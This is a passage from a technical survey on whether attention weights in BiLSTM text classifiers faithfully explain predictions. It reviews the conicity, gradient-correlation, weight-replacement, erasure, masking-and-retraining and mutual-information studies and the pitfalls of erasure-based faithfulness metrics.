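In their paper, Mohankumar and colleagues call high conicity "one of the potential reasons" why attention is not always faithful. In their conference slides, they state without that caution that because conicity is high, attention "would not provide a faithful explanation". *Explainability of Text Processing and Retrieval Methods* (2022), a survey, repeats the explanation but qualifies it with "often". The cautious wording is right, because high conicity alone does not make the weights irrelevant.

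A prediction can depend entirely on the attention weights even when the hidden states are almost parallel. For example, the states (1, 0.1), (1, 0) and (1, −0.1) have a conicity of 0.997, far above anything in the table. If the classifier ignores the first entry and multiplies the second by 20, the state margins are 2, 0 and −2. Attention weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 then give a lead of 1, and swapping the first and last weights changes it to −1, which reverses the prediction.

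States with low conicity can also have the same effect on the output. The states (1, 3) and (1, −3) have a conicity of only 0.32, but a classifier that uses only the first entry gives the same output for both. Conicity depends on all 256 dimensions of a hidden state, while a two-class linear layer responds to differences along only one direction in that space. Conicity also doesn't account for the lengths of the states, even though doubling a state's length doubles its effect on the output (leaving aside the layer's constants).

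Conicity is an average, so it can also miss a few decisive states in a long text. If ten out of 1,700 states reversed direction, conicity would fall by only about 0.01. The diabetes records seem to be such a case. Mohankumar and colleagues measured a conicity of 0.61 on them, higher than on Yelp or Amazon. But in Tutek and Šnajder's BiLSTMs, every change they made to the attention weights on this dataset reduced the F1 score to zero, which they attribute to a very small number of words that reliably indicate diabetes. The two groups used different models, so the comparison is not exact, but the F1 result casts doubt on the idea that a conicity of 0.61 makes attention meaningless.

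The question-answering results support the same conclusion. The model for the simplest bAbI task has a conicity of 0.56, the same as the SNLI model's and slightly above the Yelp model's, and its attention usually focused on the answer.

For each of 14 tasks, Mohankumar and colleagues calculated how well the attention weights correlated with gradients for the input words. If conicity were the main difference between good and bad weights, this correlation should be lower on tasks where conicity is higher. On IMDB, conicity was 0.69 and the correlation with gradients was 0.80. On the two-sentence bAbI task, conicity was 0.48 and the correlation was only 0.16. Across all 14 tasks, higher conicity tended to go with a higher correlation, with a coefficient of about +0.54. This is weak evidence, because gradients are an imperfect standard and the tasks differ in many other ways. Comparing models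 on the same task is fairer, and when Mohankumar and colleagues lowered conicity through training, agreement with gradients improved on 13 of the 14 tasks.

Similar hidden states make a ranking uninformative without making it wrong. If all the states had equal, positive margins, the attention ranking would still be correct. Similarity can therefore explain why decisions flip late and why shuffling the weights changes so little. It can't directly explain why erasing states in gradient order so often flipped the decisions of Serrano and Smith's models with fewer erasures than attention order did, because one order can beat another only if the states differ in what they contribute.

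There may be an indirect connection, because margins that are close together provide little training signal for the attention scores. The remaining differences could still decide some predictions, but training would have done little to make the weights reflect them. None of these studies measured this effect directly. The spread of the state margins would be a better measure than conicity because it captures only the differences that the classifier uses, and computing it only requires passing each hidden state through the output layer.

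## Checking the ranking by other tests

Researchers have also compared attention weights with gradients, replaced the attention weights with other weights, deleted or masked the words with the largest weights, and measured how much information each hidden state contains about the output. For BiLSTMs, the results range from almost no agreement to nearly perfect agreement. One reason is that some tests rank hidden states and others rank words, and attention can rank the states correctly even when it ranks the words incorrectly.

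### Correlation with gradients

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, trained BiLSTMs on 12 tasks and compared each word's attention weight with two other measures of its importance. The first is the magnitude of the gradient of the output with respect to the word's input, holding the attention weights fixed. The second, leave-one-out, is the change in the output after deleting the word and rerunning the whole model.

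They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which looks at every pair of words. A pair is concordant if both measures put the same word higher, and discordant if they disagree. With $C$ concordant and $D$ discordant pairs, and no ties,

$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{C + D}$$

Kendall's τ is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for reversed rankings, and about 0 for unrelated rankings. In "not a dull moment", attention ranks the positions "dull", "not", "moment", "a". If the gradient ranking swapped the first two, five of the six pairs would be in the same order in both rankings, and τ would be (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67.

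The table gives the average τ for each task, or a range where the averages differ between predicted classes. The model without recurrence processes each word separately.

| Task | Gradient, BiLSTM | Gradient, no recurrence | Leave-one-out, BiLSTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 0.38–0.40 | 0.69 | 0.33–0.34 |
| IMDB | 0.37 | 0.65–0.66 | 0.30–0.31 |
| 20 Newsgroups | 0.08–0.13 | 0.65–0.66 | 0.05–0.14 |
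| AG News | 0.35–0.42 | 0.75–0.77 | 0.32–0.35 |
| Drug-reaction tweets | 0.45 | 0.71 | 0.29–0.40 |
| Diabetes records | 0.38–0.47 | 0.68 | 0.38–0.44 |
| Anemia records | 0.42–0.43 | 0.81 | 0.42–0.44 |
| SNLI | 0.36–0.42 | 0.53–0.59 | 0.43–0.44 |
| CNN | 0.20 | 0.48 | 0.16 |
| bAbI, one sentence | 0.23 | 0.66 | 0.23 |
| bAbI, two sentences | 0.17 | 0.84 | 0.11 |
| bAbI, three sentences | 0.30 | 0.76 | 0.31 |

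A τ of 0.37 means the two rankings agree on a little over two-thirds of the pairs, compared with half by chance. On 20 Newsgroups they agree on only 54% to 57%. *An Analysis of Attention over Clinical Notes for Predictive Tasks* (Jain, Mohammadi and Wallace, 2019) reports similar figures for five medical predictions, with τ between 0.24 and 0.49 for BiLSTMs and between 0.55 and 0.89 for models without recurrence.

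Both measures assess the importance of words, so these results are evidence against the claim that attention ranks words correctly by importance, but they don't show that it misranks the hidden states. Jain and Wallace suspect that the problem comes from the recurrent encoder, which mixes information from different words.

The contrast with the model without recurrence is also partly built into the arithmetic. With the attention weights held fixed, the gradient for word $t$ in a two-class model is proportional to

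$$\sum_i \alpha_i \, w \cdot \frac{\partial h_i}{\partial x_t}$$

where $w$ is the output layer's vector. In a BiLSTM, every state can depend on word $t$, so every term counts. Without recurrence, only the term for position $t$ remains, and the gradient is $\alpha_t$ multiplied by something else. Attention is then being compared with a quantity that contains it as a factor, so some agreement is guaranteed.

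A common objection to τ is that it counts the many unimportant words as much as the few important ones. The average newsgroup post has 115 words, which make 6,555 pairs. Suppose attention ranked the five most important words perfectly and put the other 110 in random order. The two rankings would reliably agree only on the 560 pairs that include one of the top five words, and τ would average 0.085. The lowest figure in the table could therefore come from attention weights that rank the most important words perfectly.

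Jain and Wallace acknowledge this weakness and answer it with two comparisons. Gradients and leave-one-out scores correlate more strongly with each other than attention does with either, by more than 0.2 on average, although SNLI is an exception. Attention also correlates more strongly with leave-one-out scores in models without recurrence than in recurrent ones, by about 0.375. If noise from tiny weights explained attention's low correlations in recurrent models, it should have lowered these other correlations too.

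The second comparison is weak, because without recurrence a word with a tiny weight also has a tiny effect when it is deleted. The first is stronger, and suggests that the less important words have a real order, since two different measures rank them similarly even though attention does not. But someone reading a heatmap looks mainly at the top few words, and Jain and Wallace concede that attention might still agree strongly with the other measures on those.

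They also warn that gradients and leave-one-out scores are not ground truth for importance, so a low correlation can't show which measure is wrong. Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), who wrote the best-known reply to the paper, *Attention is not not Explanation*, found this part convincing but objected to its other experiments.

### Different weights, same prediction

In those experiments, Jain and Wallace kept the trained hidden states and replaced only the attention weights, so the results do apply to the states. The model gave one film review containing the phrase "what a waste of time" a 0.01 probability of being positive, and the attention heatmap emphasized "waste". When Jain and Wallace moved the attention to other words, chiefly "was", the output was effectively the same. Shuffling the weights at random changed the output by a median of 0.006.

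They also used an optimizer to search for such alternatives systematically. For each text, they looked for weights as different as possible from the originals that changed the output by no more than 0.01 (0.05 in question answering). For many texts, the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the two sets of weights came close to its maximum of 0.69. The main exception was the diabetes task, where moving the attention changed positive predictions, probably because a few words are reliable signs of the disease.

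The argument from these results is that if the model would also have predicted "negative" while attending to "was", its attention to "waste" was not the reason for the prediction, since the two words can't both be mainly responsible. A reader who sees "waste" highlighted in a heatmap may therefore wrongly conclude that this attention explains the prediction.

Wiegreffe and Pinter reply that attention may offer one explanation of several, since "existence does not entail exclusivity". They also object that the alternative weights did not come from any model. Training adjusts the attention layer together with the rest of the network, but the search detached the weights from the layer that computes them and treated each text separately. The search was almost certain to succeed with that much freedom, since an average IMDB review has 179 weights and a two-class model combines everything into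 a single number.

This reply works because two different sets of attention weights can give the same prediction and each rank the states correctly. In a two-class model with a linear output layer, the prediction depends only on the weighted average of the state margins. Suppose two states both have a margin of 2 and hold weights of 0.5 and 0.3. They contribute 1.0 and 0.6, so attention ranks them correctly. Swapping the weights also swaps the contributions, so the prediction is unchanged and the new ranking is correct too. The alternative weights are therefore no evidence that the original ranking was wrong. They do show that the prediction didn't depend on which of the two states ranked higher, which a reader of the heatmap would also want to know.

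### Whether the model needs attention

Wiegreffe and Pinter argue that a task that doesn't need attention can't test whether attention explains anything. To find out which tasks need it, they trained BiLSTMs with the attention weights fixed at equal values.

| Task | F1, learned attention | F1, equal weights |
|---|---|---|
| Diabetes records | 0.775 | 0.706 |
| Anemia records | 0.938 | 0.899 |
| IMDB | 0.902 | 0.879 |
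| SST | 0.831 | 0.822 |
| 20 Newsgroups | 0.942 | 0.934 |
| AG News | 0.964 | 0.960 |

They dropped the last two tasks from their later experiments and called SST borderline. This weakens one of the most striking results against attention, since 20 Newsgroups had the lowest correlations in Jain and Wallace's table.

But a trained model may rely on attention even if the task can be solved without it. On the same newsgroup task, Tutek and Šnajder's BiLSTM lost 9.8 points when they equalized its weights after training, compared with 0.8 points here. A network that trains with equal weights learns to do without unequal ones. Vashishth, Upadhyay and colleagues (2019) measured both effects on IMDB in *Attention Interpretability Across NLP Tasks*. Accuracy fell by 0.8 points when the weights were equal during training. It fell by 6.3 points when they were equalized only afterward, and only this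 second figure describes the model whose heatmap someone is reading.

A model's need for attention also doesn't show that its weights rank hidden states correctly. On clinical notes, adding attention to an LSTM raised the area under the ROC curve (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect) by about 0.1. Jain and colleagues then replaced the learned weights with ones based on logistic regression, a linear model that gives each word a fixed coefficient regardless of context. When they trained the LSTM with these weights, its score stayed within 0.03 of the original on all five tasks and was higher on both surgery tasks, even though the two sets of weights often differed considerably. These LSTMs needed some way to pick out relevant words in notes thousands of words long, but more than one ranking worked.

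### One text or two

Vashishth and colleagues attribute the conflicting results to differences in the kind of task. When there is only one text, the attention score of a hidden state depends on that state and on parameters shared by all texts. They argue that this attention is merely a gate, like those inside an LSTM, because it multiplies each state by a number computed from that state. When there are two texts, such as a passage and a question, the score of a state in the passage also depends on the question.

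In their experiments, shuffling the attention weights of trained models lowered accuracy by 0.9 to 7.8 points on four single-text tasks, but by 41.0 points on SNLI, 54.8 on CNN and 67 to 68 on the three bAbI tasks. In translation, where attention depends on the words produced so far, shuffling removed nearly all of the model's score.

Part of this contrast comes from the design of the models. In the basic two-text model, the classifier receives only the weighted sum of the first text's states, so the second text can affect the prediction only through the attention weights. Equal weights remove that effect, and on SNLI they lowered accuracy from 75.7% to 33.9%, about the same as guessing among three classes. This drop shows that the weights carry essential information, but not that they rank the states correctly.

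The gate argument also doesn't establish Vashishth and colleagues' conclusion that single-text weights "do not reflect the reasoning behind the model's prediction". A gate controls how much of each state reaches the classifier, so its values could rank the states well or badly, and erasure can test which.

They also asked people whether the three words with the most attention were relevant to the prediction. Raters said yes for 84% of IMDB reviews and 98.5% of bAbI stories. Shuffling the weights lowered the share of correct predictions only from 91% to 84% on IMDB, but from 98% to 24% on bAbI. The ratings were therefore a poor guide to how much the model depended on the weights.

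### Repeated training and adversarial models

Training starts from random numbers, so two runs on the same data produce different models. Wiegreffe and Pinter trained eight BiLSTMs that differed only in these starting numbers and compared their attention weights. The weights were surprisingly stable on SST but varied widely for negative predictions on the diabetes records. It is therefore less impressive that a deliberate search could find very different weights there.

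This is a fair baseline for Jain and Wallace's search, but it also limits what readers can conclude from heatmaps. If equally good models emphasize different words in the same record, a heatmap may be faithful to one model's computation, but it doesn't describe the evidence in the record.

To replace the search with something more realistic, Wiegreffe and Pinter trained whole adversarial models. For each text, the loss was

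$$\mathrm{TVD}(\hat y_a, \hat y_b) - \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\alpha_a \,\|\, \alpha_b)$$

The first term is the total variation distance between the predictions of the adversary $a$ and the ordinary model $b$. The second term rewards the adversary for distributing its attention differently from $b$, where KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence and $\lambda$ sets how much the difference counts. The adversary now had to use a single set of parameters for every text.

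The adversaries still succeeded on some tasks. On IMDB, one adversary's weights diverged from the original weights by an average of 0.615, and its F1 was 0.905, slightly above the ordinary model's 0.902. On diabetes, F1 fell from 0.775 to 0.690 at a divergence of 0.646. Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that the per-text search had made attention seem considerably easier to manipulate than it is. They also say that their own adversaries should make anyone looking for "one true, faithful interpretation" in the weights cautious.

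Their last experiment gives the best evidence in favor of attention. They used the weights from a trained BiLSTM in a simple network that processes each word separately. If those weights were arbitrary, they should not have helped a different network. The table gives the simple network's F1 with each set of weights.

| Weights | Diabetes | Anemia | SST | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
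| Learned by the simple network | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| From the ordinary BiLSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| From an adversarial BiLSTM | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

On all four tasks, the simple network performed better with the BiLSTM's weights than with the weights it learned itself. The adversary's weights were much worse on three tasks, and on SST and IMDB they were worse than equal weights. Ordinary training therefore tends to put attention at positions with informative words.

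This is evidence about how words relate to the correct label, not about which hidden states the BiLSTM used. An adversarial BiLSTM might move the evidence into the states it attends to. Its attention could then be faithful to its own states but useless to a network that sees only the words. Wiegreffe and Pinter require faithful attention to be useful without context, necessary for good performance, and hard to vary. The first requirement is reasonable for ranking words but too strict for ranking states.

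### Deleting words

George Chrysostomou and Nikolaos Aletras ran the closest counterpart to Serrano and Smith's test in *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification*. They deleted words in the order of the same three rankings. In LSTMs without their modifications, they had to remove an average of 56% of the words to flip the prediction when they followed the attention ranking, and 44% when they followed either the gradient ranking or the product ranking.

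Deleting only the top-ranked word flipped 6.2% of predictions when words were ranked by attention, 6.5% when ranked by the gradient and 8.3% when ranked by the product. The rankings therefore differ mainly further down the list, at least on average. These figures cover five tasks and two kinds of attention. Attention did worse than the alternatives, but without a random ranking for comparison, it is unclear how much better it was than chance.

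The attention, gradient and product rankings all score hidden states and then apply the scores to the words at the same positions. The paper also tested integrated gradients, which scores the words directly by adding up gradients as the input changes from a blank to the actual text. The results for integrated gradients average 0.33 on the same LSTMs. This supports Bastings and Filippova's advice to follow the whole path from word to output.

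For the simple network without recurrence, the product ranking needed only 17% of the words, compared with 41% for attention. A state's importance is a much better guide to a word's importance when each state corresponds to a single word.

### Masking words and retraining

A model may behave strangely when words are missing simply because it never saw such texts in training. Madsen, Meade and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP*, avoid this problem by retraining. They train a model, mask the 10% of words in each text that a measure ranks highest, and train a new model on the masked texts. They then compute the ranking again with the new model, mask the next 10%, and continue until every word is masked. If the measure finds important words, performance should fall faster than when they mask words at random.

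Recomputing the ranking deals with redundancy. If "great" and "liked" both reveal that a review is positive, a model might rely on "great" alone. Masking "great" would then not hurt performance, because the next model could use "liked". A new ranking should identify "liked" as important in the next round.

The score is the area between the random curve and the measure's curve, as a percentage of the largest possible area. A score of zero means the measure is no better than random masking, and 100 means performance immediately falls to the level it has when every word is masked. The results for BiLSTMs are averages of five runs, with 95% confidence intervals for attention.

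| Task | Attention | Interval | Gradient | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anemia records | 7.6 | 0.8 to 15.5 | 1.0 | 4.9 |
| SST | 15.7 | 13.3 to 18.1 | 7.6 | 37.8 |
| IMDB | 29.8 | 26.4 to 34.8 | 3.1 | 32.5 |
| SNLI | 36.5 | 33.0 to 39.5 | 18.7 | −13.9 |
| Diabetes records | 66.5 | 53.5 to 73.0 | 57.4 | 11.4 |
| bAbI, one sentence | 66.5 | 57.3 to 75.7 | 66.1 | 59.1 |
| bAbI, two sentences | 75.4 | 67.3 to 80.3 | 66.3 | 34.6 |
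| bAbI, three sentences | 77.7 | 69.6 to 87.3 | 73.0 | 25.9 |

Attention did better than random masking on all eight tasks and was among the best measures on every task except SST. All the measures did poorly on the anemia records, so attention's low score there is probably due more to the redundancy of those long documents than to a fault in attention.

The comparison with gradients may be biased toward attention. Madsen and colleagues computed the gradients for the correct label, so the choice of masked words can reveal that label. If the measure masks "bad" only in negative reviews, any review where "bad" is still visible is probably positive, and the next model can learn this. Attention weights in a single-text task are computed without the label, so masks based on them should reveal less about it. Leakage can only make a measure look worse, so it can't explain attention's advantage over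 random masking.

Like deletion, this test measures the importance of words rather than hidden states. It also can't assess a particular trained model, because every round trains a new one. Madsen and colleagues describe their scores as a property of the architecture, with the intervals indicating what to expect from a single model.

### Information in the hidden states

*Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (Wen, Subbalakshmi and Yang, 2022) estimates the mutual information between hidden states and the model's output. If attention ranks states well, those with more attention should have higher mutual information with the output.

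They can't estimate mutual information from a single text, so they pool states across texts by rank. They collect the state with the most attention from every text in the test set, then the state with the second most, and so on. Like Tutek and Šnajder, they sort the states into clusters, here 50 to 200, and estimate the mutual information for each rank. Finally, they calculate τ between each rank's mutual information and its average attention weight, weighted so that mistakes near the top count more.

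For BiLSTMs with additive attention, the average correlation was 0.92. Across all encoders, the average was 0.80 for additive attention but only 0.45 for dot-product attention. The correlation also tended to be lower when the attention weights were nearly equal, so small differences between weights don't reliably show which state is more informative.

To test whether attention had learned the ranking, Wen and colleagues froze the hidden states and trained a new attention layer. The correlation stayed the same or rose slightly on all 11 tasks. When they fixed the attention scores and trained the rest of the network, the correlation fell on every task, by 0.07 to 1.70. They also repeated Wiegreffe and Pinter's adversarial training, and the correlation fell by only 0.02 to 0.09. This fits the idea that an adversarial model can attend to unusual positions whose hidden states are still informative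 in that model.

The figure of 0.92 describes an average trend, not the ranking within a text, so it isn't directly comparable to Jain and Wallace's 0.37. Suppose the most informative state comes first in attention order in 40% of texts, second in 30%, third in 20% and fourth in 10%. The pooled information could then fall steadily with rank and give a τ of 1, even though attention ranks the wrong state first in 60% of texts.

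A state can also contain information that the model could get from other states. In LSTMs, many states may contain information about the same answer, and mutual information scores each one without subtracting what it shares with the others. Erasure tests whether the prediction depends on a state when the other states are still available.

### Tests from 2025 and 2026

Recent work on attention in recurrent networks has mostly measured plausibility, which is how closely attention matches the words people mark as important. *Regularization, Semi-supervision, and Supervision for a Plausible Attention-Based Explanation* (2025) compares a BiLSTM's attention with human annotations. *Bi-Attention HateXplain* (2026) makes a similar comparison for a recurrent hate-speech classifier and reports attention closer to the human annotations. Neither result shows which hidden states drove a prediction.

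Researchers have continued to test faithfulness on other architectures. In *CVTA*, Joshi and Hauskrecht (2026) use attention erasure to check a model that forecasts irregular measurements such as hospital data, but the model has no recurrent encoder.

*Do RUL explanations hold up?* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, October 2026) comes closer, since it includes an LSTM. Its models use 30 cycles of sensor readings to predict how many more cycles an aircraft engine can run. For each explanation method, the researchers zeroed the 20% of readings it ranked highest. With integrated gradients and with occlusion (which scores readings by blanking them out), this moved the LSTM's prediction by about 35 cycles. With attention, it moved the prediction by 13 cycles, but that attention came from a transformer. Attention could also select only moments in time, while the other methods could pick out individual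 sensors. The gap could therefore come from the model, from the coarser selection or from attention itself.

The same study also helps interpret Wiegreffe and Pinter's repeated training runs, because it shows that attention is not the only kind of explanation that changes from one run to the next. Between two LSTMs that differed only in their random starting point, the rankings from integrated gradients had a correlation of 0.63, and those from occlusion had a correlation of 0.56.

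A BiLSTM with its own attention layer would allow a proper comparison, and engineers still build such models for this kind of task. *Asymmetric-Loss-Guided Hybrid CNN-BiLSTM-Attention Model for Industrial RUL Prediction with Interpretable Failure Heatmaps* (2026) also uses windows of 30 cycles and stores the attention weights for heatmaps. Its model has one weight per cycle, so it would be easy to erase the hidden states in order of attention weight.

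### Where the tests agree and why they differ

In these tests, a BiLSTM's attention weights were not arbitrary, but they did not dependably rank words by importance. The weights helped a simpler network, identified words whose removal hurt retrained models, and tended to be larger on more informative states. However, gradients often ranked the words differently, and deleting words in the order given by other methods flipped predictions with fewer deletions. Attention usually matched word importance better in models without recurrence, as it did in Serrano and Smith's experiments.

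Two tests of attention give very different results on the bAbI tasks. Jain and Wallace found correlations (τ) of only 0.17 to 0.30 between attention and gradients, among the lowest in their study. Yet when Madsen and colleagues masked words and retrained, both attention and gradients scored at least 66 on all three tasks, among their highest results. A few words in each story contain the answer, so two measures can both find them and still disagree about the rest. On these tasks, τ mostly reflects the order of the remaining words, which hardly matter. Madsen and colleagues also found that performance dropped most steeply after masking the first 10% or 20% of words, which suggests that the measures are most reliable for the words they rank highest.

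The tests also differ in their unit of comparison. Wen and colleagues' correlation can be high even if attention ranks the wrong state first in many individual texts, and a retraining score can be high even if one model's attention is poor. Replacing the weights in a trained model tests that model on each text, but it shows whether the prediction depends on where the attention goes, not whether attention ranks the states correctly. Among these tests, only erasing states in competing orders can show that attention misranked the states behind a particular prediction, because this requires finding a smaller set of states whose erasure flips the prediction than the set found by following attention's order.

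## How an erasure result can mislead

When a rival ranking flips a decision with fewer erasures than the attention ranking, it shows that erasing a smaller set of hidden states can flip that decision. The problems below don't affect this result. They arise when people conclude more from it, for instance that the erased states were the model's reasons, or that one model's attention is more faithful than another's.

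### Context vectors the model never met

Every erasure gives the output layer a context vector that no real text produced. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) describes this problem for removal tests in general. If a model does worse after losing part of its input, the cause could be the lost information or the mismatch between the altered input and the training data.

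Rescaling limits the second possibility. The remaining weights are positive and sum to 1, so the new context vector $c_E$ is still a weighted average of the text's own hidden states, as the original vector $c$ was. Let $A$ be the share of attention that the erased states held, and $c_{\text{erased}}$ their own weighted average. Then $c = A\,c_{\text{erased}} + (1 - A)\,c_E$, which gives

$$c_E - c = A\,(c_E - c_{\text{erased}})$$

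Erasing 5% of the attention therefore moves the vector by only 5% of the distance between the two averages, while erasing 95% moves it by 95% of that distance.

After most states are erased, the context vector may be unlike any that occurred in training, even though it is an average of real states. If only the state at "a" is left in "not a dull moment", its weight rises from 0.03 to 1, and an article may never have received all the attention in training. Training also did little to fit that state directly, because the error signal that reaches a state through the context vector is proportional to its attention weight. The model's output for "a" alone could therefore depend partly on its random initial parameters.

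In *Robust Infidelity*, Crothers, Viktor and Japkowicz (2023) masked the words of "The beautiful images and solemn words" from most to least important and tracked a transformer's prediction. The probability of "positive" fell from 99% to 72% after they masked three words, then rose to 95% when only "words" was left. Such a recovery may mean that the model is reacting to the strangeness of the masked input, but confidence also rises when an erased state opposed the predicted class. For an attention classifier, a more direct check is to measure the distance from each context vector after erasure to the nearest one produced by an unaltered training text.

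A defender can reply that the test examines one trained model, and that changing the weights clearly caused the prediction to change. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) raise and accept this reply in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*. They object instead that people expect an explanation to reflect what the model learned from data, while on unfamiliar inputs the output also depends on the random seed and on design choices. They imagine a model that learns from single words and never sees a mask token. Any explanation that compares a word with the mask token then relies on an output that the data did not determine.

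Their remedy is to include altered inputs in training. For each training text, they added a copy with the same label and at least half of its tokens removed at random. This lowered accuracy by 0.7 percentage points on average, but raised it by up to 22.9 points on texts with missing tokens. Removing tokens also had less effect on the model. On a set of yes-or-no questions, removing the tokens that LIME ranked highest lowered the model's confidence by 52 points after ordinary training and by 36 after the modified training. Some of the 52-point drop probably came from inputs unlike the training texts, though the two models may also use words differently. The equivalent for an LSTM classifier would be to erase random states during training and rescale the rest, but the results would then apply to the new model rather than the one already in use.

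The formula above gives some reason to trust the comparison between rankings. The attention ranking removes the most attention possible at each step, so it tends to produce unfamiliar vectors sooner than other rankings do. If these vectors caused many of the flips, the attention ranking should have had an advantage. But in most of Serrano and Smith's models, the gradient-based rankings had erased much less attention when the decision flipped. Unfamiliar inputs are a better explanation for odd results late in the erasure, after most of the attention has been removed.

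### How to remove things, and how much to keep

An erasure result also depends on how the inputs are removed. In *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) compared ways of highlighting the important patches in breast MRI scans for a vision transformer. They removed patches in ranked order and measured the area under the confidence curve, where lower is better. When they painted the patches black, a random ranking scored 0.355 and the other rankings scored between 0.346 and 0.358. When they blocked the patches inside the attention computation, the random ranking scored 0.512 and the two best methods scored 0.336. Painting patches black probably disrupted the model so much that it hardly mattered which patches were removed. This is evidence for erasing at the attention layer, although it comes from one task and a model with only 57% accuracy.

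Two methods may also leave different amounts of input in place. Some recent tests for large language models keep each word with a probability equal to its importance score, so a method that gives higher scores keeps more words. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (Huang and Chan, January 2026) showed that this can badly distort a comparison. On film reviews, random scores kept about 80 words and attention weights about 17. Random scores got 0.132 on the measure that rewards keeping the right words, and attention got 0.052. All six established methods in that comparison did worse than random scores.

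Huang and Chan correct this by raising a method's scores $s_1, \dots, s_m$ to a power $a$, chosen separately for each method so that

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} s_i^{\,a} = \pi$$

Every method then keeps the same expected share $\pi$ of the words. They repeat the test for values of $\pi$ from 0.05 to 0.95 and take the area under the resulting curve. With this control, random scores came last on the film reviews for both language models they tested.

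Ranked erasure partly controls for how much is removed, because after ten erasures every ranking has removed ten states. The share of attention left can still differ, so a report should give it. Erasing every state above a fixed weight doesn't control for the number removed, since a model with a few large weights would lose far fewer states than one with evenly spread weights. Huang and Chan also acknowledge that keeping equal amounts doesn't make the altered inputs natural.

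Retraining the model after each removal, as Madsen and colleagues did with BiLSTMs, makes inputs with missing parts familiar to it, but the resulting scores can also mislead. In *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, Song, Cha and Seo (2023) altered importance maps for images without using the model or the data. Such changes can't add information about the model, yet they often improved the maps' scores, apparently because blurry masks score better on the test.

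### A fragile model can look well explained

A decision flips when the contributions of the erased states add up to more than the original lead. A model with narrow leads will therefore tend to flip after few erasures under any ranking, including a random one. If model A's decisions flip after fewer erasures than model B's, A's attention may rank states better, or its decisions may just be easier to overturn.

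*Normalized AOPC* (Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues, 2024) shows the same problem in a related score, the average drop in output over the steps of a removal test. It compares two linear models with four inputs. The inputs contribute 0.2, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.4 in the first model, and 0, 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2 in the second, so both models output 1. Removing the inputs in the correct order scores (0.4 + 0.7 + 0.9 + 1.0)/4 = 0.75 for the first model and (0.7 + 0.9 + 1.0 + 1.0)/4 = 0.90 for the second. Both rankings are perfect, and the second model scores higher only because it relies mostly on one input.

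Edin and colleagues suspect that flip tests have the same flaw. They correct their own score by rescaling it between the lowest and highest values that any order of erasure could reach on a text. The correction changed the rankings of models much more than the rankings of explanation methods within a model. On AG News, Kendall's τ between the rankings before and after correction was only 0.25 for models, compared with 0.90 for methods. They recommend the correction even when comparing two models that differ only in their random seed.

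Real classifiers can differ greatly in how easily their predictions change when words are erased. Crothers and colleagues compared two transformers, BERT and RoBERTa, that detect toxic Wikipedia comments about equally well, with F1 scores of 90.3 and 90.7. As they masked words in order of importance, BERT's prediction never changed for 9% of the comments, while RoBERTa's never changed for 86%. RoBERTa's stability could be a strength, because about 91% of the comments were harmless, and removing words from a harmless comment rarely makes it toxic.

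*Enjoy the Salience* makes a comparison that needs this caution. It trained transformers with an extra loss that pulled attention toward likely keywords, and it reported more faithful explanations because decisions flipped sooner. On four of the five datasets, however, they flipped sooner under all four explanation methods, including two that don't use attention weights. We would expect this if the new models had simply become more fragile. The paper gives only one set of random-order figures, so readers can't check whether they had. Fragility may not be the whole story, because on one dataset the fraction removed in attention order fell from 0.40 to 0.19, while the other methods' fractions fell by only 0.09 to 0.14. The paper also chose the strength of the extra loss that gave the lowest fraction removed on development data, so it tuned the new models to the same measure it used to judge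 faithfulness.

The best safeguard is to report three numbers for each model on the same texts: the number of erasures needed to flip the model's decision in attention order, the average number needed in random orders, and, if the output layer is linear, the size of the smallest set of hidden states whose erasure flips the decision. Here are invented results for two models on texts with 100 hidden states.

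| Average number of erasures | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Attention order | 20 | 45 |
| Random order | 24 | 80 |
| Smallest flipping set | 4 | 40 |

Model B's attention ranking is closer to the best possible order, although model A's looks better from the first row alone. Model A's ranking needs five times the minimum number of erasures and barely beats random order, while model B's needs only five erasures more than the minimum. Attention closes 4/20, or 20%, of the gap between random order and the best possible order in model A, and 35/40, or 88%, in model B.

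Edin and colleagues have to compute their limits by search, which took about ten minutes for a text of 512 tokens. When the output layer is linear, sorting the contributions almost instantly finds the smallest set whose erasure flips the prediction.

The raw counts don't measure the quality of the ranking, but they are still useful to someone who wants short explanations. That person cares how many states it takes to flip a decision, whatever the reason, and model A is better by that standard.

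Random order is also easy to beat. *On the Lack of Robust Interpretability of Neural Text Classifiers* (2021) found that importance scores beat random ones in a removal test even when the classifier was untrained. The paper counts this as a failure, although a faithful method should find the words that most affect an untrained network's output. Still, the result means that beating random order doesn't show whether the model learned anything sensible.

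### What a flip leaves out

Counting flips shows only whether the top class changed. Suppose erasing one state lowers the predicted class's probability from 0.99 to 0.55, and erasing a state in another text lowers it from 0.52 to 0.49. With two classes, the predicted class's lead in log-odds falls by 4.4 in the first text and by 0.12 in the second, but only the second counts as a flip. Plotting the lead after each erasure would show both changes.

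Flips do have an advantage over measures based on probability. If one model's logits were twice another's, both models would rank the classes the same way and every flip would happen at the same step, but the first model's probabilities would be more extreme. The average drop in probability would then differ even though the two models always make the same decisions. It makes sense to report the flip and the lead together.

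The flip test also favors rankings that depend on which class the model predicted. The gradient and product rankings use that class, whereas attention weights are the same for every class. Poolpol and colleagues measured the effect of using the class. Grad-CAM, a gradient-based method, scored 0.336 when it explained a particular class, and attention from the last layer scored 0.407 (lower is better). When they averaged Grad-CAM's maps over all the classes, its score worsened to 0.475, behind attention.

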